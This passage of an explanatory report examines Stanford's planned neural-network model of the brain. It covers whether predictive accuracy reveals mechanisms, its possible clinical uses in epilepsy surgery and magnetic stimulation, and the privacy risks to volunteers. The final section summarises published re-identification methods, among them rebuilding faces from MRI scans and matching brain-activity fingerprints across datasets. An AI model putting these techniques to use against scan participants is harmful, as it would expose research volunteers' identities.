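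These positions are partly compatible. Brunton could accept that prediction helps but still think that recordings of people lying motionless leave out too much. Mineault could want to scale up the brain models first while accepting that the body matters.

### Same predictions, different mechanisms

Here, explaining a brain response means describing its mechanism: which parts are involved, what each does, and how changing one would affect the others. Accurate predictions don't show that a model has the right mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same output.

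Suppose two circuits each pass a signal through two cells. In circuit A, the first cell doubles the signal and the second triples the result. In circuit B, the first cell multiplies the signal by six and the second passes it on unchanged. Both circuits multiply any input by six, so an experimenter who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart. But if the input is 1 and the experimenter adds 1 to the signal between the cells, circuit A produces (2 + 1) × 3 = 9 and circuit B produces 6 + 1 = 7.

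Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, give the example of Ptolemy, an ancient astronomer who accurately predicted the planets' positions with a false theory, in which they moved on small circles carried around by larger ones. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes how Newton's theory later covered every orbit, as well as falling apples and ocean tides, with a single law.

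### A network that predicted orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues repeated this history with a neural network. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions.

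They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A network that had already worked out the law while learning to predict orbits should need only a few examples. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

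To find out which law the network was following, they trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a computer search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when they ran it on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

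Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggest that such networks learn just enough to do well at the task they were trained on. Networks trained on lists of moves usually chose legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. A network trained to predict voxels could similarly learn just enough about the brain to predict voxels.

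### Stanford's reply to the orbit experiment

Four Stanford researchers, including Tolias, whose group built the mouse model, traced the failure to the network's design (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026, *From Kepler to Newton*). The original network treated positions like words, with 7,000 separate labels for each coordinate. It had to learn from scratch that neighbouring labels meant neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it couldn't have found a law that depends on distance.

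Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network then predicted orbits well but still didn't represent the force precisely. It represented the shape of each planet's ellipse, which is how the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them.

The force appeared clearly only when they restricted the network to the last two positions. Two positions are enough because, over a short time step,

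next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

For example, suppose a planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. If it was at (0.98, −0.20) and is now at (1, 0), it would next reach (1.02, 0.20) if it kept the same velocity. Gravity pulls it back by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, so it arrives at (0.98, 0.20). A network given only two positions has to calculate that pull to predict the next one, but a network given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve.

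Liu and colleagues checked how well they could read each quantity from the networks' internal activity, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| | Network given 2 positions | Network given 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | About 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Error when predicting further ahead | Higher | Lower |

This shows that a general-purpose network trained on prediction can contain the real mechanism. But the network that represented the force more precisely was the worse predictor, so ranking the two on accuracy would have favored the curve-fitter. Liu and colleagues also chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and they acknowledge that researchers have to know what to look for inside a network. Nobody knows what to look for in a model of most of the brain.

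### Good scores with the wrong cause

Brain models have the same problem in practice. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models that were trained only on written text and never given any sound. Their features still predicted activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to speech, even in areas that process simple properties of sound.

Toneva's explanation is word length. Words with more letters usually have more speech sounds. "Cat" has three of each, and "elephant" has eight letters and seven sounds. The auditory cortex responds to the sounds, while the language model's features contain the number of letters. Suppose the two counts correlate at 0.9, and the number of sounds correlates at 0.5 with a voxel's activity. A model that only counted letters could then correlate with that activity at about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

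Toneva's team tested this by removing information about word length from a language model's features. Toneva writes that the ability to predict the auditory cortex "immediately vanished". The figures in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023) are less clear-cut. In the early auditory cortex, removing the number of letters reduced the models' original performance by more than 30%, and removing the number of words reduced it by more than 25%. Features that describe speech sounds contributed the most. These losses overlap, so they can't be added together. Word length evidently accounts for a good part of the match, but these figures don't show that it accounts for all of it.

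Toneva's team noticed the problem because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In a less familiar area, researchers might not have thought to check. Choosing words carefully would help. For example, a model that only counts letters predicts the same response to "though" and "window" because both have six letters, but "though" has two sounds and "window" has five.

Another check is to use sentences whose meaning depends on word order, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, reports on an fMRI study in which large language models organised the meaning of such sentences quite differently from people. This difference may not show up in ordinary stories, because the words alone often make it fairly clear who did what.

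There is less evidence that models of film-watching miss the plot. *When Brain Models See Movies but Miss the Story* (Yanjiang, 2026), a blog post about the Algonauts contest, bases this claim on the contest's baseline, a linear model whose average correlation fell from 0.20 on familiar kinds of film to 0.09 on new kinds. The baseline lost 55% of its score, while TRIBE, the winner, lost only about a third. But a model can do worse on a new film because the pictures or soundtrack are unfamiliar, or because the scans are noisier. The contest scored only how well models matched the scans, so its results can't show whether any model followed a story.

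A direct test would be to show two groups the same scene after different openings, one in which the man at the door is a burglar and one in which he is a locksmith. Since both groups see and hear the same scene, a model can predict how their responses to it differ only if it carries information over from the opening.

### Does an explanation need the body?

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* sets out the case for modelling the body in detail, starting with feedback. Most inputs to the relay station between the eye and the visual cortex don't come from the eye, and many come back from the visual cortex. Textbook diagrams often show only the path from the eye to the cortex. Animals also change what they sense by moving, so their brain activity helps determine their next input.

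The mechanics of the body matter too. The essay describes a dead trout that undulates in a current and surges upstream towards a rock. The swirling water and the trout's flexible body produce the whole movement. Someone who trained a network to predict a living trout's swimming could therefore credit the trout's brain with work that its body does. Brains also move knees and elbows indirectly, by controlling the muscles that exert force on them.

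The essay suggests modelling parts separately, at different levels of detail, and joining them at natural bottlenecks, so researchers need not simulate everything at once. Motor neurons are one such bottleneck, because every command to the muscles passes through them.

Work on the fruit fly is probably closest to achieving this, because researchers have mapped the wiring of its brain and nerve cord and can simulate its body with physics software. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) calls models that combine brain, body and behaviour "neuromechanical digital twins". Researchers could use one to study how a fly keeps walking on rough ground. The fly's nerve cord can generate a walking rhythm without feedback, but the fly needs signals from its legs to recover from a stumble. Researchers could switch those signals off in the simulation and observe how the fly's walking changes.

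A network might also learn the body's effects from data, without an explicit model of the body. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* says this could work in principle but will probably be intractable in practice. The effects depend on attention, the state of the body and perhaps a lifetime of experience, so the network could need an enormous amount of data.

How much this matters for Stanford depends on the task. People watching a film in a scanner can't change what happens in it, and behavioural data added little to the mouse model, so a model of passive viewing can probably do without most of the body. But Yamins has mentioned opening a bottle as the kind of ability the digital brain should cover. Brunton's premise is strong for that task, because the force of a person's grip depends on what their fingers felt a moment earlier. A participant who has to lie still can't provide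 much data about that. *Computational neuroethology*, a recent editorial on simulating natural behaviour, says that surroundings, social context and the results of earlier actions also shape what a nervous system has to compute.

### What researchers can do with an accurate model

The main reply to the sceptics is that researchers can experiment on an accurate model. In *Foundation models and digital twins of the brain*, Tolias says digital twins allow "limitless" simulated experiments, including tests of theories at a scale impossible in living brains. Toneva similarly proposes treating AI models as model organisms, like mice or fruit flies. Nobody designed mice to test theories of the brain, so researchers have to find out how mice work before they can learn much from them.

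The word-length study is a good example of such an experiment. Toneva's team removed one kind of information from a network and left the rest in place, which nobody could do to a listener. *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?* examines the inside of the mouse model and compares its artificial units with biological neurons. These experiments show how the network makes its predictions, but researchers still need recordings to find out whether the brain does the same thing.

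Researchers can also use a model to decide which recordings to make. *In silico neuroscience* (Bersch and Gifford, 2026) describes a tool called BERG that generates simulated brain responses to pictures and language, so that researchers can screen many ideas before testing the best ones on people. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 possible experiments would reveal something new, and a laboratory can run only 50. Choosing at random, it would find one on average. If it used a model to choose and a fifth of the chosen experiments succeeded, it would find ten. However, researchers who choose this way will tend to overlook effects that the model can't represent. TRIBE v2 discards most information about where things are on the screen, so it would be a poor guide to experiments about position.

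Comparing several models partly avoids this problem. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses provoking disagreement between models of the brain. If two models both predict a response of 2 to a photograph, scanning someone who looks at it can't show which is better. But if they predict 1 and 3 for an altered version, at least one must be wrong. The Kempner Institute's work on controlling monkeys' neurons distinguished between models that had seemed equally accurate, which supports this approach.

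A model's predictions can also be useful before anyone understands them. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* points out that the main US funders of medical and scientific research have a combined budget of more than $50 billion, about 250 times that of the national arts agency. Taxpayers presumably pay that much for research because they want practical results. If a model leads to better drugs or stops seizures, most people won't mind that nobody can explain it. But the same essay also cites the orbit experiment as a warning, since a network that can only continue familiar orbits can't help send a rocket to the moon. Predictions without a mechanism are most trustworthy in conditions like those in the training data.

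### Networks as hypotheses

Yamins, whom Weiler interviewed about the plan, offers a different answer to the complaint that a huge network is as hard to understand as a brain. He treats a network trained on a task as a hypothesis that a brain area works like a system with that design and that task. The hypothesis doesn't include the network's billions of weights, so it is much shorter than a full description of the network. Researchers can test it by changing the task or the design and checking whether the network still matches the brain.

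This is an explanation, although it accounts better for why an area responds as it does than for how its cells produce the response. But a network trained on brain recordings, as Stanford plans, comes without such a hypothesis, so the team will have to find the explanation inside the network after training it.

One argument is that a good enough network will resemble the brain anyway. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) discusses the hypothesis that networks trained on large and varied datasets converge on the same representations, and that the brain's visual system may converge on them too. Mineault considers convergence the default but examines four gaps between networks and the visual cortex, and notes that other researchers dispute the general principle. Even a perfect match in representations would not fully settle whether the network explains the brain, because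 two systems can reach the same representation by different steps, just as circuits A and B reach the same output.

### From prediction to explanation

Serre and Pavlick think foundation models can help explain the brain if researchers also identify the computations that produce a model's predictions, connect them to established theories of the brain and mind, and design experiments to test the connection. They also suggest building in constraints like those of evolution and development, because training on more data may improve a network's predictions without leading it to solve problems the way the brain does.

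One of their examples shows how this could work. Researchers can add a particular pattern of numbers to a language model's internal activity and change its response to "good" into "bad". A different pattern changes it into the Spanish "bueno". The same patterns work for other words, so the model seems to represent some relations between meanings as fixed steps in a certain direction. If the brain does something similar, then

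activity for "bad" − activity for "good" ≈ activity for "cold" − activity for "hot"

and researchers could check this with brain recordings. Serre and Pavlick think that such work is worthwhile even if the network's mechanism turns out not to be the brain's, because it produces hypotheses that experiments can reject.

By their standard, existing models don't yet explain much. They judge that the mouse model's links to cell types and wiring don't show how the cortex computes. Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, sometimes did so accurately without any information about the task. It relied on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices, which is not how people make decisions.

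The sceptics' central premise, that accuracy alone doesn't identify a mechanism, therefore has strong support from both the orbit network and real brain data. Mineault's premise that prediction enables mechanistic insight has some support too, but so far researchers have mostly gained insight into the networks. The best example of learning about a brain is probably the mouse model, which helped researchers work out which similarities between neurons predict a connection. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of mouse cortex with some biological structure built in could predict the effects of optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically altered neurons on or off. Predicting those effects is much better evidence of a mechanism than another accurate prediction of undisturbed activity.

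### What Stanford's benchmarks would need to test

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute plans to test its model on held-out conditions, on other groups' data and against simpler baselines. All three tests measure prediction. The orbit network did very well on comparable tests, since it predicted solar systems that it had never seen and easily beat simple baselines. Benchmarks that could detect a wrong mechanism would have to include other kinds of test:

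| Test | How Stanford could do it | Error it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove simple features | Take out word length, loudness and brightness, then score what remains | A match that depends on counting letters |
| Withhold an input | Run the model without the task instructions | Predictions that ignore the task, as some of Centaur's did |
| Keep the words or pictures the same | Change only the word order, or the opening of a story | A model that misses who did what, or the plot |
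| Make models disagree | Choose stimuli for which rival models predict different responses | A tie between models that work differently |
| Ask for something new | Train the model briefly to predict a related quantity, such as reaction times | Rules of thumb that work for only one task |
| Disturb the system | Predict recordings made while researchers stimulate the brain | Activity that merely occurs together |

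A poor result on one test wouldn't always mean the mechanism is wrong. For instance, the auditory cortex responds to the sounds in a word, so removing word length also removes some of what a correct model should predict. The team would have to decide in advance which features count as too simple for each brain area.

Most of these tests would take little work compared with collecting 14,000 hours of scans. Removing features and withholding inputs require no new recordings, and outside groups could run both tests if Stanford releases its model and data as promised. The tests that use matched stories or models that make different predictions need scans of people taking in specially designed material, so the team would have to plan for them before each campaign starts. Recordings of stimulated brains are the hardest to get, and the institute has not described any campaign that would collect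 them.

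## Could the model guide diagnosis and treatment?

The planned model could help researchers design diagnostic tests, but using it to choose treatments would require evidence that the project has not announced plans to collect. The model will learn how brains respond to what people see, hear and do, whereas a drug or a magnetic pulse changes the brain directly. Doctors are already testing simpler methods for epilepsy and depression that use each patient's own recordings.

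### The proposed uses

Yamins told Weiler that the main purpose of a digital brain would be medical, and described three uses. Chan reported the fourth:

- choosing pictures or sounds that could help to diagnose conditions such as ADHD, epilepsy or depression
- aiming magnetic stimulation at the right part of the brain in people with depression that drugs haven't relieved
- comparing psychiatric drugs, including working out afterwards what a different drug, or none, would have done
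- finding where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased to a healthy state.

Yamins said that helping with diagnosis and treatment "would justify the whole endeavor", though he doesn't expect the model to work as a therapist. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched the project as an effort to "accelerate treatments for brain disorders". On its project page, the institute is more cautious, saying the model "could" help with them in the longer term.

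### Choosing stimuli for a diagnosis

Choosing diagnostic stimuli is the most realistic of the four uses, because the model is designed to predict responses to pictures and sounds. Researchers could run thousands of film clips through it, pick the few that seem most likely to distinguish patients from healthy people, and scan people watching only those.

Suppose the average response to a clip is 2 in healthy people and 3 in people with depression, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A doctor who diagnoses depression when the response is above 2.5 will misclassify about 31% of each group. Averaging the responses to nine equally good clips would cut the standard deviation to a third and the error rate to about 7%, if each person's variations were independent from clip to clip. In practice, someone who responds unusually to one clip will tend to respond unusually to others, so the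 gain would be smaller.

An error rate of 7% can still be too high. If 50 out of 1,000 people tested have the condition, the test will detect about 47 of them, but it will also flag about 63 people who don't have it.

A model trained only on healthy volunteers could predict the 2 in this example but not the 3. The team could look for people whose responses differ from the prediction, but an unusual response isn't necessarily a symptom. It could come from a bad night's sleep or from knowing the film by heart.

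### Why a treatment is harder to predict

Suppose that whenever someone sees a certain picture, region A of the brain responds with a strength of 4, region B with 2 and region C with 1. Two models can explain this:

- **Chain:** A drives B at half of A's strength, and B drives C at half of B's.
- **Fork:** A drives B at half of A's strength and C at a quarter of it. B has no effect on C.

The two models make the same prediction for every picture, because B is always half of A and C is always a quarter of A. Suppose a patient's C is overactive but too deep for a magnetic coil to reach, so doctors use the coil to lower B's activity by 1 instead.

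| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only, either model | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Picture with B lowered, chain | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Picture with B lowered, fork | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The treatment halves C's activity if the brain works like the chain, but has no effect on C if it works like the fork. The team could record responses to a million pictures without learning which is true.

Real recordings contain some clues, because brain activity fluctuates even when the picture stays the same. A chance rise in B also raises C in the chain but not in the fork. But if a fourth region drives both B and C, they will fluctuate together in the fork too. OPM-MEG could show that B responds before C, which would fit the chain, but this could also happen in the fork, because the signal from A might take longer to reach C. The direct way to tell the chain from the fork is to stimulate B and measure C.

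Drugs raise a further problem because they change how the brain handles its inputs, whereas a picture is only an input. In the chain, for example, a drug might weaken B's effect on C from a half to a quarter. Recordings of people who haven't taken the drug contain no information about that change, so the team would need recordings with and without the drug. Those would cover only that drug at the doses tested, and comparing it with a second drug would also require recordings of people taking the second one. Yamins told Weiler that researchers can measure how psychiatric drugs operate, but did not explain where the measurements for the model would come from.

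### From volunteers to one patient

A model that works for healthy volunteers may work less well for patients, and the reason can be hard to identify. Suppose its predictions correlate with the scans at 0.4 in volunteers and 0.3 in patients. The illness could explain the gap, but so could patients moving more during the scans. If that movement made their noise ceiling 0.6, compared with 0.8 for volunteers, the model reached half the ceiling in both groups. Patients also often take medication, which can alter the brain's responses separately from the illness.

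Doctors also have to treat individual patients, who may differ from the average. If half of patients benefit most from stimulation one centimetre in front of a landmark and the other half from stimulation one centimetre behind it, the average target is the landmark itself, which is best for nobody. The team could adapt the model to a patient with some extra scanning, as Meta did with TRIBE v2. But if the patient only watches films in the scanner, the adapted model will learn how that brain responds to films, but not whether the causal structure is a chain or a fork.

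The published plan doesn't close any of these gaps, because the only campaign the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute has described involves no patients, drugs or stimulation. Later campaigns could include patients, and the outside datasets the team will use for validation could include recordings of stimulated brains.

### Virtual brains for epilepsy surgery

Epilepsy surgery is the closest clinical test of a personal brain model. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of people with epilepsy keep having seizures despite medication. For many of them, the best hope is an operation to remove the epileptogenic zone, the smallest amount of cortex whose removal would stop the seizures. No test can measure this zone directly, so doctors infer it from several kinds of scan and recording. Surgery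 on the temporal lobe leaves 60 to 80% of patients free of seizures in the long term, compared with 40 to 60% for surgery elsewhere in the brain.

Viktor Jirsa's team in Marseille developed a model called the Virtual Epileptic Patient to locate the zone. As Makhalova, Medina Villalon and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual epileptic patient brain modeling*, describe it, the method combines MRI scans, a map of the brain's connections and recordings from electrodes that surgeons have inserted into the patient's brain. It works roughly like this:

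1. The MRI scans give the shape of the patient's brain and the main connections between its regions.
2. The team assigns each region equations that can switch from normal activity to a seizure.
3. A computer adjusts how excitable each region is until the simulated seizures resemble the ones that the electrodes recorded.
4. The team takes the most excitable regions as the likely source, and can delete regions from the simulation to try out an operation.

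A much simplified version shows why this might help. Suppose a region has a seizure when its own excitability plus the input from its neighbours exceeds 1. Region P has an excitability of 1.2, so it starts seizures by itself. Region Q has an excitability of only 0.7, but it receives 0.4 from P during a seizure, for a total of 1.1. The electrodes record seizures in both regions. Removing P stops the seizures in both, but removing Q leaves P seizing.

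The main early evidence comes from a study of existing electrode recordings from 53 patients, which *Emerging personalized virtual brain models* summarises. Doctors had also identified about 60% of the regions that the model identified. For the 25 patients who had surgery, the researchers calculated what share of the model's regions the surgeons had left in place. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports that this share averaged 0.407 in patients who still had seizures afterwards and 0.028 in those who became seizure-free. One would expect this difference if the model had found seizure-causing tissue that the surgeons missed. But nobody went back to remove that tissue, so the study can't show that doing so would have helped.

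Another group built its models from MEG and MRI, without electrodes inside the brain, which makes its data more like Stanford's. *An individual data-driven virtual resection model based on epileptic network dynamics* describes tests on 24 children who had already had surgery. Each child's model identified one volume of brain to remove. The model's result matched the surgical outcome in 19 cases (79%), with the volume typically lying inside the removed tissue when surgery had worked and outside it when surgery had failed. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that the outcomes were split 13 to 11, so always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 13 times. With so few children, the models' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60 to 90%.

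Because doctors can't observe the epileptogenic zone, researchers also have no known answer to check their methods against. In *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated 30 patients, each based on a real one. Researchers know where a simulated patient's seizures start, so they can measure how often a method finds the right place. However, a method could do well on simulated seizures and still fail on real ones if the equations behind the simulation are wrong.

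### The EPINOV trial

The randomised trial EPINOV is testing whether the Virtual Epileptic Patient improves surgery. The Institute of Systems Neuroscience's *Closing ceremony of RHU EPINOV project* (2023) lists 12 French epilepsy centres, though Physics World gives 11, and the plan was to enrol 356 patients. According to trials.co's *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)* (2018), a copy of the trial's registry entry, doctors receive the model's data for only one of the two patient groups. The main measure of success is whether a patient is free of seizures, without disabling side effects, after 12 months.

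EPINOV counts cured patients instead of measuring agreement with doctors, so it addresses the question that the earlier studies left open. Zhao and colleagues warn that doctors who are more confident about the location of the zone don't necessarily cure more patients, and they consider models like this one largely investigational.

The team hasn't yet reported the main result. *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, EBRAINS's account of a session at a 2025 meeting, reports that the evaluation phase is expected to end in late 2026, followed by analysis in Marseille. At the session, Huifang Wang, one of the model's developers, presented two patients' cases. According to the model, removing less tissue could have stopped the second patient's seizures. That is a useful hypothesis, but surgeons can't repeat the operation to check it.

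Even a well-run trial could miss a worthwhile benefit. According to EBRAINS, about 40% of patients still have seizures after surgery. If the model raised seizure freedom from 60% to 70%, a trial of 356 patients would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. A good result wouldn't put the model straight into hospitals either, because the commercial version of the software, produced by the company VB Tech, needs further clinical testing of its own.

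### Aiming magnetic stimulation with a patient's own scan

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head produces brief magnetic pulses that drive small currents through the cortex beneath it. Doctors use TMS for depression when drugs have failed. Yamins told Weiler that "people don't know how to point them exactly right now", and that a digital brain could help find the target that gives the most benefit for the least stimulation.

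Some doctors already use a patient's own fMRI to choose where to stimulate the brain. The subgenual cingulate, a region linked to depression, lies too deep for ordinary magnetic coils to reach, so doctors look for a spot in the prefrontal cortex, near the surface, whose activity tends to fall when the deep region's activity rises. This relies on the chain model's assumption that stimulating one region will change the other. Only a trial can show whether relying on that assumption improves treatment.

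Cole, Phillips and colleagues (2022) tested such a treatment at Stanford in *Stanford Neuromodulation Therapy (SNT)*. They gave 29 people with treatment-resistant depression either real or sham stimulation, ten times a day for five days. Four weeks later, depression scores had fallen by an average of 52.5% with real stimulation and 11.1% with sham. The difference is large, but both groups had the coil aimed by fMRI, so the trial can't show how much the aiming contributed. The unusually intensive schedule might explain most of the benefit.

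A larger British trial came closer to testing the targeting itself. In *Connectivity-guided intermittent theta burst versus repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, Morriss, Briley and colleagues (2024) divided 255 patients into two groups. For one group they chose the target from each patient's fMRI, and for the other they used a standard target and an ordinary structural MRI scan. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them over 26 weeks. The groups also received different patterns of pulses, so a less effective pattern in the fMRI group could in principle have hidden a benefit from better targeting. Still, personal fMRI targeting has yet to show a clear advantage over standard care, and a more elaborate model would have to do better.

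### How these methods differ from Stanford's model

| | Virtual Epileptic Patient | fMRI-guided stimulation | Stanford's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data | One patient's | One patient's | About 100 volunteers' |
| Main recordings | MRI and electrodes in the brain | fMRI at rest | 7T fMRI, OPM-MEG and behaviour |
| Type of model | Equations for connected regions | Correlations between regions | Large neural network |
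| Output | Tissue that may start seizures | A place to put the coil | Responses to sights, sounds and tasks |
| Test in patients | Randomised trial awaiting results | Randomised trials with mixed results | None announced |

The epilepsy model is much cruder than Stanford's will be, but it has an advantage for planning treatment. Its developers built in assumptions about which regions influence which, so it makes a specific prediction about what will happen if a surgeon removes one. That prediction may be wrong, but doctors can check it against the patient's recovery. Stanford's network will have to learn these influences from data that may not be enough to reveal them. It could still be a useful starting point, because a model that already describes typical brains might need fewer recordings from each patient.

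If EPINOV shows that the epilepsy model works, that success would also carry over only partly to depression. A seizure has a fairly clear physical signature and often starts in a limited part of the brain. Depression has neither feature, and doctors measure it mainly by asking patients how they feel.

### Tests that would justify clinical use

To show that the model can guide magnetic stimulation, researchers would need to test it in roughly this order:

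1. **Predict recorded effects of stimulation.** The team would fix its predictions, then compare them with recordings of stimulated brains that it hadn't used in training. The model should beat a simple map of which regions are active together.
2. **Predict differences between people.** If stimulating the same spot raises activity in a deep region in one person and lowers it in another, the model should predict which is which. A model that predicts only the average effect can't personalise treatment.
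3. **Predict past treatment results.** Researchers would give the model the scans and coil positions from a finished trial, without the outcomes, and check whether it can tell who improved.
4. **Choose targets for new patients.** A small study would check that the model's targets are safe and practical, and that stimulating them changes brain activity as predicted.
5. **Run a randomised trial.** Every patient would receive the same pulses on the same schedule, with the coil aimed by the model in one group and by the best existing method in the other. Neither the patients nor the people rating their symptoms would know who was in which group.

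The first test is difficult because Stanford's two instruments are badly suited to recording the immediate effects of a magnetic pulse. The pulse can exceed one tesla at the coil, while the OPM sensors need a field close to zero. A 7-tesla scanner would exert strong forces on the coil whenever current ran through it. The team could instead scan people before and after a course of stimulation, or use recordings that other groups have made with weaker scanners or EEG.

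The last test would need many patients. If 50% improve with standard aiming and 60% improve with the model's help, researchers would need about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Stanford plans to keep refining the model, but researchers would have to use the same version throughout the trial, because a result for one version wouldn't automatically apply to the next.

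Drugs would need a similar sequence of studies, beginning with recordings of people before and after they take each drug. A diagnostic test could skip the stimulation studies, but it would have to work at other hospitals and on people whose diagnosis is still uncertain. Doctors usually have to tell depression from another condition with similar symptoms, which is much harder than telling severely ill patients from healthy volunteers.

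## What protects the people whose brains are recorded?

Volunteers will depend mainly on an ethics board's review, the removal of names and faces from the data, and limits on who can download it. These measures should make it hard for a stranger to identify the person in a recording. They offer much less protection against someone who already knows that a person took part, or who has another scan of the same brain.

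The project's aim of sharing data widely conflicts with its aim of collecting a lot of data from each person. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute wants researchers worldwide to have the data for free, under public or controlled access, and each volunteer may give about 140 hours of recordings. That much data helps with modelling, but it also gives anyone who identifies a volunteer a lot of information about that person.

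### Recognising a face in a scan

fMRI studies normally include a structural scan, a detailed image of the head's anatomy. It shows the skin as well as the brain, so software can rebuild the face in three dimensions. An attacker can then make pictures of that face from different angles and use face-recognition software to compare them with photographs. Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants*, made 81 such pictures from each scan and tried to match 182 people to photographs using only free software.

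The usual defence is to remove or replace the face before sharing the scan. Schwarz, Prakaashana and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing de‐facing software MiDeFace and mri_reface according to privacy protection*, tested two programs that do this, using Microsoft's commercial face recognition:

| Scans | Face-recognition software | People | Matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Free | 182 | 58–59% |
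| Unaltered | Microsoft's | 207 | 98% |
| Altered with MiDeFace | Microsoft's | 207 | 12% |
| Altered with mri_reface | Microsoft's | 207 | 8% |

Removing the face therefore works well but not perfectly. A skilled attacker can paste an average face onto a scan whose face is missing. Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024), in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, describe tests on 157 people in which this raised the match rate from 3–10% to 28–38%, depending on the program used to remove the face.

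In all these tests, the right answer was among a couple of hundred candidates. Jwa and colleagues simulated what would happen with more. A method that matched 10% of scans with 157 candidates matched 0.8% with 6,500, roughly the number of Black women aged 25 to 29 in the Pittsburgh area. With 865,000 candidates, roughly the number of adults aged 20 to 49 in the area, it matched 0.03%. Pasting in an average face raised the last two figures to 8.6% and 0.6%. The percentages are rough because the simulation used random numbers instead of real faces, but having more candidates certainly makes matching harder.

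That is reassuring if someone has an unknown scan and must search a whole city to find whose it is. A colleague or former partner who knows that a particular person took part has a much easier task, because Stanford plans to record only about 100 people. Volunteers who visit the campus 70 times or more will also find it hard to keep their participation secret.

Someone trying to identify a volunteer may not need the face. Kibsgaard, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging*, found that details like age, race, income and location were the main privacy weakness of the datasets they examined, while test scores posed little risk. If 50 of the volunteers are women and their ages are spread evenly over 25 years, only about two will be of each age. Giving ages in ten-year bands would leave about 20 women in each full band.

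Stanford's first campaign adds a risk because participants will describe what they saw and heard. If they speak aloud, friends could recognise their voices. The team could release transcripts instead, but people sometimes mention details that might identify them, such as where they grew up or what a scene reminds them of.

### Recognising a brain

A brain scan with the face removed still shows the brain, which is also distinctive. *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026) reports near-perfect matching of structural scans of the same person that showed only the brain, even when the scans came from different types of scanner. The method compared the images directly, without training a network.

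Brain activity can also identify people. Researchers divide the brain into regions and calculate how closely the activity in each pair of regions rises and falls together. With 68 regions, this produces 2,278 numbers, one for each pair, which together serve as a "fingerprint". To find the same person in another dataset, researchers look for the most similar fingerprint. According to *Spine-prints*, an early fMRI study identified up to 95% of 126 people at rest in this way.

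MEG gives similar results. In *Brief segments of neurophysiological activity enable individual differentiation* (2021), da Silva Castanheira, Orozco Perez and colleagues matched two halves of the same session for about 95% of 158 people. For 47 people who came back on another day, almost seven months later on average, they matched 89% using the pairs of regions and 98% using the strength of each region's rhythms. Thirty seconds of recording was enough to match 84% using the pairs of regions and 62% using the rhythms. *Multiplexity of human brain oscillations as a personal brain signature* compared 40 people from one MEG study with 183 from another and identified all 22 who had taken part in both.

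Holding back some of the data wouldn't protect people much. In *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome*, Byrge and Kennedy (2019) needed as few as 40 of 64,620 connections to identify a person, and no particular connections were essential.

But an attacker who matches two recordings learns the person's name only if one of them already has a name attached, as a hospital scan might. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, therefore separate re-identifying a person from singling them out. They asked experts to rate 34 types of brain data, and the experts judged only unaltered structural scans "identifiable". They rated raw fMRI and MEG "distinctive", meaning that the data can single a person out but pose no obvious risk of revealing who it is. The main reason is that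 hardly any brain scans are publicly linked to names, with Poldrack's own among the few exceptions.

I would not lean too hard on these ratings.

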